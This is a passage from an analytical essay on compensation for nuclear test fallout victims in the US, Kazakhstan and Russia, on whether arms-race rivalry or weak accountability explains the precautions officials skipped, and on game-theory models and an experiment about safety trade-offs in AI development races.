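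The rule also leaves people out. Before 2025, downwinders could qualify only if they had lived in certain counties of Utah, Nevada and Arizona. A child who drank contaminated milk in Idaho could not qualify, however large the dose. Others lived in an eligible county but cannot find documents from the 1950s to prove it.

By May 2008 the Justice Department had approved 44.7 percent of claims from people who took part in the tests, compared with more than 70 percent of claims from the other groups, according to AllGov's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Program*. Missing records may explain part of the difference, but some of these claimants may have had diseases the program did not cover.

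### The program lapses and returns

Congress let RECA expire in June 2024. The Senate had voted the year before to widen the program, but Republican leaders in the House refused to hold a vote, citing the cost. By then the program had paid $2.6 billion to more than 41,000 claimants, according to Stone's article in the University of Cincinnati Law Review.

Congress revived and widened RECA on 4 July 2025 as part of a tax and spending law, which passed the Senate 51–50 and the House 218–214. Kimball (2025), in *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims*, attributes this partly to Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri whose vote the party's leaders needed and whose constituents near St. Louis were worried about radioactive waste from bomb production. Concern about waste in Missouri therefore helped downwinders in New Mexico, where the United States tested its first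 bomb, gain coverage.

The table shows the main changes. The amounts before 2025 and the new deadline come from *Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program (RESEP)*, a guide for claimants.

| | Before the lapse | Since July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Downwinders | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Test participants | $75,000 | $100,000 |
| People near certain bomb-project waste sites | Not covered | $25,000 or more |
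| Downwind areas | Listed counties in Utah, Nevada and Arizona | Adds New Mexico, Idaho, the rest of Utah and all of Mohave County, Arizona |
| Last day to file | June 2024 | 31 December 2027 |

The compensation law still does not cover Las Vegas. Consumer prices are about two and a half times what they were in 1990, when Congress passed the original law, so $100,000 now buys less than $50,000 did then.

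On 17 November 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had received more than 67,000 claims since the renewal, approved more than 14,000 and awarded more than $1 billion. Seven months earlier, its *Awards to Date 04/14/2026* (2026) had listed 24,382 claims, 3,046 approvals and one denial. More than half of those claims came from people near waste sites. Many test participants had died or already been paid, and only 99 of the claims came from them.

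About 53,000 claims were still pending in November, minus any the department had denied. It approved about 1,500 a month between April and November. At that rate it would need almost three years to approve the rest, but the trust fund that pays them expires at the end of 2028. The department has been speeding up, so it may still finish in time, although people can file new claims until the end of 2027.

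In August 2026 James Moylan, Guam's Republican delegate to the House, introduced a bill to widen RECA again. It would raise payments to $150,000, reimburse medical expenses and extend the program by 15 years, according to Exchange Monitor's *House bill would broaden RECA eligibility, raise compensation and extend program* (2026). Claimants without government records could use sworn statements to show where they had lived or worked. *Radiation Exposure Compensation Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), from Moylan's office, lists Guam, Colorado, Montana and all of Nevada and Arizona among the places the bill would add.

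AIP's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) lists two Republican and nine Democratic cosponsors for the bill. The House sent it to two committees on 17 August, the latest action in FastDemocracy's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

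Stone argues that RECA should be permanent, like the fund for victims of the attacks of 11 September 2001. That fund accepts claims until 2090 and bases payments on each person's losses. It can pay up to $250,000 for the suffering caused by one type of cancer, plus lost income. The main objection to a permanent RECA is cost, since even the current short extension could cost $7.7 billion.

### Kazakhstan and Russia

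Kazakhstan passed its compensation law on 18 December 1992, a year after independence. The law divides the land around the Semipalatinsk site into zones by estimated dose. People who lived there during the testing years can receive a one-time payment whether or not they are ill, and the amount depends on the zone and how long they lived there. The law also provides benefits such as extra leave and earlier pensions.

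This approach does not require anyone to decide which diseases radiation causes. But it spreads the money over many more people, so the payments are far smaller than RECA's, and a person with cancer may receive the same amount as a healthy neighbor. Prices in Kazakhstan also rose more than tenfold in 1993 and again in 1994, so a late payment could lose most of its value.

In December 1991 Russia's parliament gave veterans of "special risk units" the same kinds of benefits as Chernobyl cleanup workers. The group included soldiers from nuclear exercises such as Totskoye. Like American veterans, they had to show they had taken part, which was harder because the army had kept the Totskoye exercise secret.

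### What late payment does to incentives

The table shows how long people waited for a law that would pay them without requiring proof of cause. Payment often took longer. The Justice Department, for example, did not start processing RECA claims until 1992.

| People exposed | Date of exposure | Date of law | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers at Desert Rock I | November 1951 | May 1988 | 36 years |
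| Residents of St. George, after Harry | May 1953 | October 1990 | 37 years |
| Soldiers at Totskoye | September 1954 | December 1991 | 37 years |
| Residents of Dolon | August 1949 | December 1992 | 43 years |
| New Mexico downwinders, after Trinity | July 1945 | July 2025 | Almost 80 years |

Some delay was unavoidable because the cancers took years to appear. But a distant payment looks cheap to the person making the decision. If a government can earn 3 percent a year above inflation, it needs to set aside only 33 cents to pay a dollar in 37 years, and 9 cents to pay a dollar in 80.

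The limits on who could claim made the expected cost smaller still. Before the 2025 renewal, the Justice Department had approved about $1.37 billion for downwinders. At $10 million per death, the estimated 2,500 deaths from thyroid cancer alone come to $25 billion. Adding the upper estimate of 12,000 deaths from other cancers brings the total to $145 billion. The payments therefore covered roughly 1 to 5 percent of the harm. Accounting for the delay would lower that share, while adjusting the older payments for inflation would raise it somewhat. An official who cared only about future compensation would have given the harm a weight (*w*) of around 0.05 or less.

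That official would also have known that someone else would pay the compensation. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, and RECA's money comes from a trust fund run by the Justice Department. Gordon Dean, Lewis Strauss and Alvin Graves all died before RECA became law in 1990. Kazakhstan pays compensation for tests ordered by a Soviet government that no longer exists.

Officials often responded to the possibility of claims by managing the evidence. They kept confidential files, avoided publicity and, if Christensen was right, used research partly to discourage lawsuits. An agency that expects to be sued can reduce people's exposure or make it harder to prove, and the second is usually cheaper. The AEC did pay for the horses with beta burns, which everyone could see.

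Charging the testing program for radiation at the time, unlike compensating people later, would have given it a financial reason to reduce exposure. About 4,500 people in St. George received an estimated 3 rem each through 1955. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's example rate of $5,200 per person-rem, that comes to $70 million today, or about $6 million in 1953 money. By comparison, the first five Nevada bombs had cost about $2 million to fire. For the Harry test, a 500-foot tower would have cost $53,000 more than the 300-foot tower the AEC used. If Harry accounted for 80 percent of the town's dose, the taller tower would have paid for itself by reducing the dose from that test by little more than 1 percent.

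## Was rivalry the reason?

Rivalry explains why the United States and the Soviet Union tested so many nuclear weapons so quickly, and why officials sometimes hurried. It doesn't explain well why the United States failed to warn families about contaminated milk, measure most soldiers' doses or make uranium mines safe, because those precautions would have been a small burden on the weapons program. A better explanation is that cancer appears years after exposure and is hard to trace, so the agencies that caused it seldom had to answer for it.

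### The case for rivalry

The timing of the main decisions supports rivalry as a cause. In March 1949 the AEC ruled out a test site at home except in a national emergency, but it changed its mind after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb and the Korean War began. During that war, the military moved its soldiers closer to the explosions and raised their dose limit. In August 1949, the testers in Kazakhstan had permission to ignore bad weather because the first Soviet bomb mattered so much.

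Officials also gave rivalry as their reason. Fehner and Gosling report that after the first Soviet thermonuclear test, in August 1953, the Joint Chiefs of Staff feared losing America's "substantial lead in destructive capability". In December they proposed a larger stockpile of very powerful weapons and small battlefield ones, and Eisenhower approved it two months later. Several of the 1955 Nevada tests were for small weapons of this kind.

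Rivalry had its clearest effect on fallout in 1961. After a pause of almost three years, the Soviet Union resumed testing and exploded 50 weapons in the open air in 60 days. Their total yield was greater than that of all earlier tests by all countries combined. President Kennedy, who had been hoping for a test ban, resumed American tests within weeks and approved an open-air series in the Pacific the following March. He would probably have waited longer if the Soviet Union had kept to the pause, although the military and the AEC were already pressing him to resume.

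This evidence shows that rivalry raised *B*, the gain both governments expected from a test. To find out whether rivalry also lowered *w*, the weight they gave to harm, we need to look at the precautions officials skipped. A government that gave harm its full weight would have taken every precaution whose burden was smaller than the harm it prevented.

### Ignorance, and the price of milk

Genuine ignorance of the risks explains some of the exposures. In 1950 nobody could say how many cancers a given dose would cause, and most of the cancers among survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had not yet appeared. Soviet scientists did not expect fallout far downwind in 1949. Both governments became more careful as they learned more. The Soviet Union evacuated villages in 1953, and the AEC tightened its rules in 1954.

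But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because officials didn't always look for harm where they could easily have found it. The AEC still had no method ready for testing milk after more than two years of tests in Nevada. In October 1957, its own medical advisers stated publicly that "it must be assumed that some harm will result from fallout radiation", including a small rise in leukemia deaths. They recommended holding as few tests as scientific and military needs allowed. Most of the fallout from Nevada had already landed by then, so their statement came too late for most people downwind, but officials could no longer claim ignorance for what they did afterward.

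Four weeks of safe canned milk for all 700 children under two in Washington County, Utah, would have cost about $5,000, assuming each child drank a quart a day at 25 cents a quart. By comparison, the AEC later spent an extra $53,000 on each of its taller towers. A warning after the Harry test would not have delayed any test.

The monitor in St. George worried about starting rumors. If rumors had led to protests that closed the Nevada site, the weapons program would have lost time, so rivalry may have contributed indirectly to the silence about milk. We can test this idea by looking at how officials behaved when no test site was at stake.

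### The uranium miners

In 1948 the AEC promised to buy all the uranium ore that American mines could produce. Several thousand men, many of them Navajo, went to work in the Southwest. Most worked underground, where the ore gives off radon, a radioactive gas. Doctors had reported in 1879 that most miners in a uranium-bearing range in central Europe were dying of lung cancer. *Begay v. United States* (1984), a decision of the federal district court in Arizona, quotes a 1952 American health report, according to which people in that part of Europe had known "for centuries that the miners die in the prime of life".

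*The Uranium Miners*, by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, reports that by 1951 the Public Health Service had found more radon in American mines than anyone had reported in the European ones, and had told the AEC that ventilation would reduce the danger. The same year, two researchers showed that the particles radon decays into stick to dust and stay in the lungs. Their finding raised the estimated lung dose 76-fold, enough to explain the European deaths.

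The AEC treated beryllium differently. Beryllium is a light metal used in bombs, and its dust can cause fatal lung disease. People became ill soon after exposure, and in 1948 newspapers reported deaths at an Ohio plant and in the surrounding neighborhood. The AEC set an exposure limit that June, its New York office enforced it, and nobody became ill after that. The same office wanted to require safe conditions in uranium mines. AEC headquarters replied that the law gave it no authority over the mines, and took uranium buying away from the New York office.

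At a closed AEC meeting in 1956, a doctor from the agency's biology and medicine division said the plan was to "sit tight" while the states dealt with the mines. Merril Eisenbud, a safety specialist who had first raised the problem in 1948, answered that if the price of ore did not cover ventilation, "we will have to change the price".

Public Health Service doctors examined the miners for years without warning them about cancer. They had promised the mine owners not to alarm the men in return for access to the mines. The government gave miners their first leaflet about the danger in 1959 and set its first enforceable limit in 1967. By 1990, 410 of the 4,100 miners in the study had died of lung cancer, when about 75 would have been expected. Those roughly 335 excess deaths are about three times ACHRE's estimate of the radiation deaths among all 220,000 atomic veterans.

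Rivalry created the demand for uranium, and the judge in *Begay* thought it also explained why officials did not warn the miners. He found that they feared the miners would quit and interrupt production needed for national security. But the committee found no evidence that officials had relied on national security when they decided not to act. Duncan Holaday, who directed the study, testified that nobody had told him to hold back for that reason.

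The effect of safety rules on production is disputed. A Colorado official claimed in 1960 that a proposed standard would have shut 98 percent of the mines. But in 1959 federal inspectors began visiting the mines that the AEC leased to private operators, and radon levels there fell dramatically within ten months. The inspectors closed some sections temporarily while the operators fixed them.

The speed of the illness and the publicity about it can explain the difference in treatment, but rivalry cannot, because beryllium and uranium went into the same bombs and the AEC was the main buyer of both.

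### Did protection weaken as the rivalry grew?

If rivalry led officials to give less weight to harm, protection should have weakened as the rivalry intensified. The table compares protection with the intensity of the rivalry for the United States.

| Period | Rivalry | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1949–51 | First Soviet bomb, then war in Korea | The AEC opens a test site in Nevada |
| 1952–53 | War in Korea continues | The military moves troops from seven miles to two and doubles their dose limit |
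| August 1953–June 1954 | First Soviet thermonuclear test | The AEC halts most activity in Nevada for months, then adopts stricter rules |
| 1957–58 | The Soviet Union launches the first satellite, and Americans fear its missiles | The AEC contains a test underground, and both countries pause testing |
| 1961–62 | 50 Soviet tests in 60 days | The United States tests mainly underground at home, and sets off its large open-air explosions over the Pacific |
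| 1963 | Months after the Cuban missile crisis | A treaty bans open-air tests |

The changes up to mid-1953 fit the prediction, but the later ones do not, and they match public alarm better. The 1954 rules followed the fallout on St. George and the deaths of the Utah sheep. In the Pacific, the Bravo explosion of March 1954 sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The testers then enlarged the danger zone from 67,000 to 570,000 square miles and applied much stricter weather rules to the next explosion, which they postponed for two weeks.

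Alarm about fallout also led the AEC to test underground. In 1956 two scientists, David Griggs and Edward Teller, proposed burying small bombs deep enough to contain the radioactivity, and estimated that drilling a hole would cost about as much as building a tower. On 19 September 1957 the AEC exploded a 1.7-kiloton bomb, Rainier, 899 feet below the top of a mesa in Nevada, and no radioactivity escaped. The AEC could not have counted on this method in 1951, because nobody had yet shown that it worked. But the search for it began only when public opposition threatened open-air testing.

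A weakness of the comparison is that scientific knowledge and public alarm were growing at the same time as the rivalry, so protection might have improved even faster without a rival.

### Why the rivals stopped

In 1954 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, favored a pause in testing because he thought the latest tests had put the United States "a lap ahead". The weapons laboratories objected that the Soviet Union could hide small tests and that a long pause would slow their work. Four years later Eisenhower's science advisers concluded that a test ban would "freeze the edge" the United States had. A technical conference with Soviet experts had also made progress on ways to detect cheating. In August 1958 Eisenhower announced that the United States was ready to pause testing at the end of October.

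Rivalry therefore did not force either country to keep testing in the open air. It could even give the leading country a reason to pause, if that country expected to stay ahead. But the approaching deadline also caused a rush. The United States held 37 tests in Nevada in the 50 days before it, although 18 of these were safety experiments and most of the rest were small.

On the final evening, the testers had a bomb hanging from a balloon, but its shock wave might have damaged Las Vegas. They let the midnight deadline pass without firing it. Although they were in as much of a hurry as they had ever been, they gave up the test to avoid damage that everyone would have seen.

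Between the 1963 treaty and 1992, the United States carried out another 713 tests in Nevada, all underground. In 1958 the AEC's scientific advisers had judged that everything except missile defenses and explosives for digging could be tested underground. So once the Rainier test had shown how to do this, the United States could get most of the military benefit without open-air tests. Some later underground tests still leaked radioactive gas.

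### Money, mixed duties and secrecy

Cost and convenience explain some choices better than rivalry does. The AEC sometimes spent freely to save time, as a government that cared only about winning would, but it also defended testing in Nevada by citing the money it saved. Competition among the armed services also added tests. In August 1957 Strauss told Eisenhower that he had already halved the number requested for the next series. He then complained to the Defense Department about unnecessary tests, too many designs and too much competition among the services. It is hard to attribute fallout to rivalry with the Soviet Union when the United States did not need the test to keep up.

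The AEC's conflicting duties were another cause. According to a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC gave most of its attention and resources to developing weapons and promoting nuclear power, and less to regulation. If this conflict mattered, we would expect the agency's health staff to have lost arguments even when nothing was urgent, and doctors outside the agency to have been more cautious.

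Some of the evidence fits rivalry as the reason. Shields Warren, the head of the AEC's health division, lost the argument in 1952 over how far troops should be from the blasts. But Warren did not consistently defend health. Wilhelm Hueper, a government cancer researcher, reported that Warren had him ordered that year to cut any mention of lung cancer among European miners from a talk to Colorado doctors.

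The Navy's Bureau of Medicine, which was outside the AEC, refused in 1952 to let crews spray ships with radioactive material for training. ACHRE records that the bureau would accept only sealed sources, the kind instructors already used in basic training. Its job was to protect sailors' health, not to make the exercise realistic. The refusal shows that a medical office with the power to say no could use it during the Korean War. But the trainers had sealed sources as a substitute, so we can't tell whether the bureau would have stopped something the Navy valued more.

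Officials hid facts that were of no use to an enemy, which suggests they used secrecy to protect themselves. Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) quotes a 1947 AEC memo that withheld documents about experiments on people if the documents might harm public opinion "or result in legal suits". The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report* notes that AEC officials were meanwhile saying in public that only national security justified secrecy. In the 1950s the government secretly collected human bones, including those of stillborn babies, to measure fallout in them. The committee found it easier to document public relations reasons for that secrecy than security reasons.

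Officials also used true statements to give a false impression. On 15 February 1955 Strauss announced that the hazard from Nevada had been "successfully confined to the controlled area of the Test Site". Eight days later he told his fellow commissioners that the testers apparently always plastered St. George. In April, according to The Press' *Dangers from Tests* (1955), he said that Americans had generally received less radiation from that year's Nevada tests than they got from nature every few days. That may have been correct as a national average, but a family in southern Utah could not learn its own dose from it.

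Rivalry gave officials a legitimate reason to keep weapon designs secret. They then used the same habits of secrecy to avoid criticism and lawsuits.

### Who bore the risk

Armies are used to accepting casualties, which may have made cancer decades later seem unimportant. If so, we would expect the armed forces to have also exposed their men to delayed harm in routine work unrelated to the bomb.

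Asbestos aboard ships is an example of ordinary service causing delayed harm. In *Asbestos-related cancer in naval personnel*, Gun and Kendall (2023) studied British and Australian veterans, including men who had attended Britain's nuclear tests. British sailors who had been at the tests developed mesothelioma, a cancer usually caused by asbestos, at 2.62 times the national rate, compared with 2.57 times for British sailors who had not. The studies of test veterans found no link between lung cancer and radiation dose. Gun and Kendall do not examine what the navies knew about asbestos at the time, so their results do not show that officers knowingly accepted the harm.

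Political weakness helps explain who was exposed, which rivalry alone does not. Conscripts had to obey orders, and Kazakh villagers could not vote out the government that tested near them. *What The Mines Left Behind* (Wild, 2026) describes how Navajo men took mining jobs because there was little other work on the reservation. Their families are still seeking compensation. Ranchers in Utah had more influence, but people in Las Vegas benefited from the tests. When a Nevada legislator introduced a bill in 1955 asking the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to leave the state, both Las Vegas newspapers called the idea nonsense. In an AEC transcript from that February, Strauss explains that the tests had brought the state prosperity.

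It is hard to tell whether governments chose deserts and steppes because few voters lived there or because testing there would expose fewer people. A government that weighed everyone's health equally would have chosen the same places, but it would have had no reason to withhold warnings from the few people who lived there.

Neither Britain nor France was competing to lead the arms race, and both were allied with the United States. Britain tested nuclear weapons in Australia from 1952 to 1957. France began testing in Algeria in 1960 and moved to Polynesia in 1966, where it tested bombs in the open air until 1974, 11 years after the superpowers had agreed to stop. If the intensity of the race determined how much risk a government accepted, we would expect France to have stopped sooner.

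The comparison is imperfect because both countries had their own reasons to hurry. Britain wanted to develop a hydrogen bomb before a test ban could prevent it, and France wanted a deterrent that did not depend on Washington. They also held these tests far from their own cities, so the civilians at risk were mostly Australians, Algerians and Polynesians. France's record is better evidence of how a government treats distant people than of how it discounts harm to its own people. Britain also favored a lower exposure limit than the AEC would accept in Nevada.

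### Was deterrence worth the cost?

Fehner and Gosling argue that the Nevada tests led to better and safer weapons and "helped deter an all-out hot war". When the physicist Ernest Lawrence argued for more tests before Congress in 1957, he used a figure of 50 million deaths in a nuclear war. Estimates of deaths from Nevada fallout include about 2,500 from thyroid cancer and up to 12,000 from other cancers. If the tests reduced the chance of a war that deadly by more than about 1 in 3,400, they prevented more deaths than they caused. Even with Meyers's much higher estimate of 359,600 deaths, a reduction of about 1 in 140 would have been enough.

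Nobody can show that the tests reduced the chance of war, let alone measure by how much. Eisenhower told Strauss in August 1958 that the AEC's proposals for continued testing led only to an indefinite arms race. Still, a reasonable official could have believed that the tests prevented more deaths than they caused.

But this argument defends the program as a whole, not how officials ran it. They could have held the same tests while advising parents to avoid fresh milk, giving every soldier a film badge and paying enough for uranium to cover mine ventilation. The country would have received the same benefit with these precautions, so that benefit cannot justify omitting them.

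In 1955 the AEC gave residents information about fallout, and the Nevada tests went ahead. It gave the Public Health Service most of the monitoring outside the site and let the Service's officers tell residents their instrument readings. It also handed out thousands of booklets and showed a film about fallout in St. George. This counts against the argument, which a defender of the AEC could make, that frank warnings would have closed Nevada and delayed the weapons. But the material did not give residents a frank account of the cancer risk, so 1955 does not prove that people would have accepted the tests if they had known everything.

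The historian Barton Hacker judges the AEC more favorably. According to Blackwell's synopsis of *Elements of Controversy*, his history of radiation safety at the tests, he concluded that the agency took every precaution to avoid harming people and that medical studies suggest the precautions worked. He also found that top officials in Washington had claimed the tests involved no risk. His judgment fits the agency's success in preventing radiation sickness, but it is hard to reconcile with the contamination of milk by fallout.

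### What rivalry explains and what it excused

Rivalry is the main reason people were exposed to nuclear tests at all. It also explains most of the haste, including the Soviet decision to ignore the weather in 1949 and the return to open-air testing in 1961. Much of this harm could be what the first section called justified sacrifice, where a government fully weighs the harm but expects a larger gain.

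Rivalry was probably only part of the reason troops were placed where they were in 1953. The war in Korea made realistic training seem urgent, but the Marine Corps also wanted to secure its own future, and the Army's psychologists had already found that the exercises hardly changed soldiers' fears. Rivalry probably led officers to give less weight to the men's safety, though the evidence does not show how much less.

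Rivalry was mostly an excuse for the missing badges, the untested milk, the unventilated mines and the secret clinic in Semipalatinsk. The Soviet Union had reason to hide details of its fallout, which could help foreign scientists work out how a bomb was built, but those scientists would have learned nothing useful from a villager's blood test. The case that rivalry was an excuse is strongest for the uranium miners, because the AEC protected beryllium workers during the same arms race. It is weaker for the milk, since fear of losing the Nevada site may have played a part.

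The miners' treatment suggests that the AEC usually gave delayed harm very little weight, so rivalry could not have reduced that weight much further.

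## Do models and experiments show that racing makes people accept more danger?

In mathematical models, competitors who fully understand a danger can still accept a lot of it if precautions slow them down and losing would hurt them. In an experiment that simulated an AI race, players often responded to a rival's risky move by taking a risk themselves. This evidence is weaker because every player had a rival, so we don't know how much risk they would have taken alone. The models fit the haste of nuclear testing better than they fit the lack of precautions, because many of the missing precautions would not have slowed the tests.

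A modeler can remove a rival from a race and see what changes, which historians cannot do with the Soviet Union in the 1950s. The answer depends on what the modeler assumed. Most of these models are about AI developers, but much of the reasoning applies to any race for a dangerous technology.

### A leader and a follower

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

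A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. The leader wants as much safety as possible without letting the follower overtake it. The follower has two options:

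- It can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *D*.
- It can let the leader win, which gives it *s*(1 − *e*).

Undercutting pays if *s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), or more simply if *s* > *D*/*e*. The most safety the leader can afford is therefore

*s* = min(1, *D*/*e*)

which is also the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader can afford 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25 percent. The follower would then have to cut its safety to 0.45 to win, and its expected payoff is 0.45 whether it does so or not. A lead of 0.4 would let the leader take every precaution.

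Both teams count the disaster in full, as a total loss, so *w* is still 1 in the terms of the first section. They accept the risk because they would otherwise lose the race, and the danger comes from the value of winning.

But a risk that makes sense for each team can still leave both worse off. With enmity of 0.4, the leader's expected payoff is 0.75 and the follower's is 0.45. If both had to take every precaution, the leader would still win, and the leader would get 1 and the follower 0.6. Both would therefore gain from an enforceable agreement to take every precaution.

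### Can it be dangerous to know a rival's strength?

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. They assumed each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2 | Chance of disaster, *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 0.5 |
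|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

In the middle column, a team that knows nothing expects to win half the time. Giving up one percentage point of safety raises its chance of winning by half a point. But it also adds a one-point risk of disaster to the half of cases it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain, so the team has no reason to cut safety. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to do so. When two teams know they are almost level, the leader has to give up nearly all its safety to stay in front.

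In the last column, knowing both capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own, so more information does not always increase the danger. Knowing neither is safest in both columns, but this is hard to arrange because developers usually know something about their own progress.

The teams in this model choose once and cannot react to each other. They can therefore use information to judge how hard they must race, but it cannot help them keep a promise to slow down.

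### Watching a rival slow down

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modeled two firms that can change how fast they develop their technology at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, slower than a firm's top speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* as its own technology improves and shrink at rate *β* as its rival's technology improves.

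The firms can either race at top speed or pace themselves, which means advancing no faster than safety research. The outcome depends on the disaster risk from racing, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a single rate:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot sustain pacing, because either would gain by racing.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing regardless of the rival no longer makes sense, and pacing is stable.
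- In between, both are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9, two level firms each get a payoff of 0.40 if both slow down and 0.345 if both race. A firm with a small lead gets 0.340 if it slows down for a while and its rival keeps racing. Both firms would therefore prefer that they both slow down, but neither gains by slowing down alone.

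Fudenberg and Koh then let the firms hide new technology until they release it. Before the release, a firm can race in secret and build a lead that it keeps even after its rival finds out. At moderate levels of risk, pacing survives only if the delay before release is short, so openness makes the race safer here.

This is consistent with the earlier result because the two models involve different uses of information. Learning that a rival is close behind can push a team to hurry, but teams gain less from breaking an agreement if their rivals find out quickly.

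Faster detection can also backfire. In a companion model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a firm that stops can never restart. When the danger is high enough, each firm would stop if the other did. If news of a stop travels slowly, both may race until disaster, but if it travels quickly, each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. Distrust is worse, because if each firm thinks its rival will probably never stop, both race until disaster in every stable outcome of the model.

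### More racers and bigger prizes

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.) In the model, if the same total resources are split among more firms, more goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

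When there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to lose more than it gains from achieving AGI. Dziuda explained in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that a firm that drops out would still suffer if another firm caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to separate the reasons for hurrying. In Gan's main example, three AI companies race through the final stage of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they had to follow the pace that maximized their combined payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent.

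Gan calculated how much an extra month of delay must reduce the hazard before a company accepts it. (A reduction of 1 percent means 0.01 off the total hazard over the whole period.) For a racing company the figure is about 8.3 percent, made up of three parts:

| Reason to hurry | Share of the required reduction, percent a month |
|---|---|
| Later profits are worth less than earlier ones | 0.25 |
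| The company ignores the losses its speed may cause the other two | 0.50 |
| Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning the commercial prize | 7.5 |

Under the common pace, the companies would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percent.

The prize's share of the risk depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the prize for speed first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the possible improvement. If the companies first start counting all the harm their speed could do to one another, the chance falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the prize then accounts for only 39 percent of the improvement. Neither cause has a single correct share because the two multiply each other.

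The inputs are also assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose a strength of competition that would make companies put half their computing power into making AI more capable. The calculation therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce that race, not how strong it actually is.

One result is that requiring every company to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, instead of 5 percent, would lower the chance of catastrophe only to 54 percent. The companies would use part of the extra protection to go faster.

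### Do people behave like this?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a race on real people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online and analyzed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

Each player ran an imaginary company. In every round, the player chose either Safe development, which moved the company one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid slightly more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who went farthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

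A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The setback was more likely the more often they had chosen Unsafe. For a player who had always chosen Unsafe, the chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

These rules create a trap even at 90 percent. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one makes a single Unsafe move, that player wins with only a 10 percent risk of a setback and can expect about 99 points, while the other gets about 9. But if both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only about 7.

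After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent in each of the other two. The researchers had planned to compare the 60 and 90 percent groups, and found no difference between them. They added the 10 percent group later. Its higher rate is hard to interpret because 69 percent of its players were South African, compared with 23 percent of players in the 60 percent group. Once the researchers adjusted for nationality and other traits, the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

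Players' taste for risk did not matter much either. Before the race, each player had picked one of six gambles, and those who picked riskier ones were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

The rival's last move mattered most. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. Even this result is somewhat uncertain, because in a separate analysis that allowed for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the link was less than half as strong and fell just short of statistical significance.

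The evidence that falling behind leads players to take more risk is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically clear in only one of the two fullest analyses. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern tended to reverse, and those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again.

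Fernández Domingos and Han looked for effects of the rival's move and race position only after their planned tests had failed, which makes a chance finding more likely. They also had no group that developed the technology without a rival, so the experiment is evidence of how people behave within a race, not of whether racing makes them take more risks. Earlier contest experiments come closer to answering that question. By their summary, people often gamble more when risk can improve their rank or when the winner takes most of the prize, although the effect varies with the rules.

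### Do the models fit nuclear testing?

Some of the nuclear testing record fits these results well. In 1961 the United States resumed testing within weeks of the Soviet Union, much as players answered one Unsafe move with another. In 1958 Eisenhower's advisers supported a test ban partly because the United States was ahead, and in the 2013 model a bigger lead lets the leader take more precautions. The weapons laboratories warned that the Soviet Union could hide small tests, and a firm that races in secret poses the same problem.

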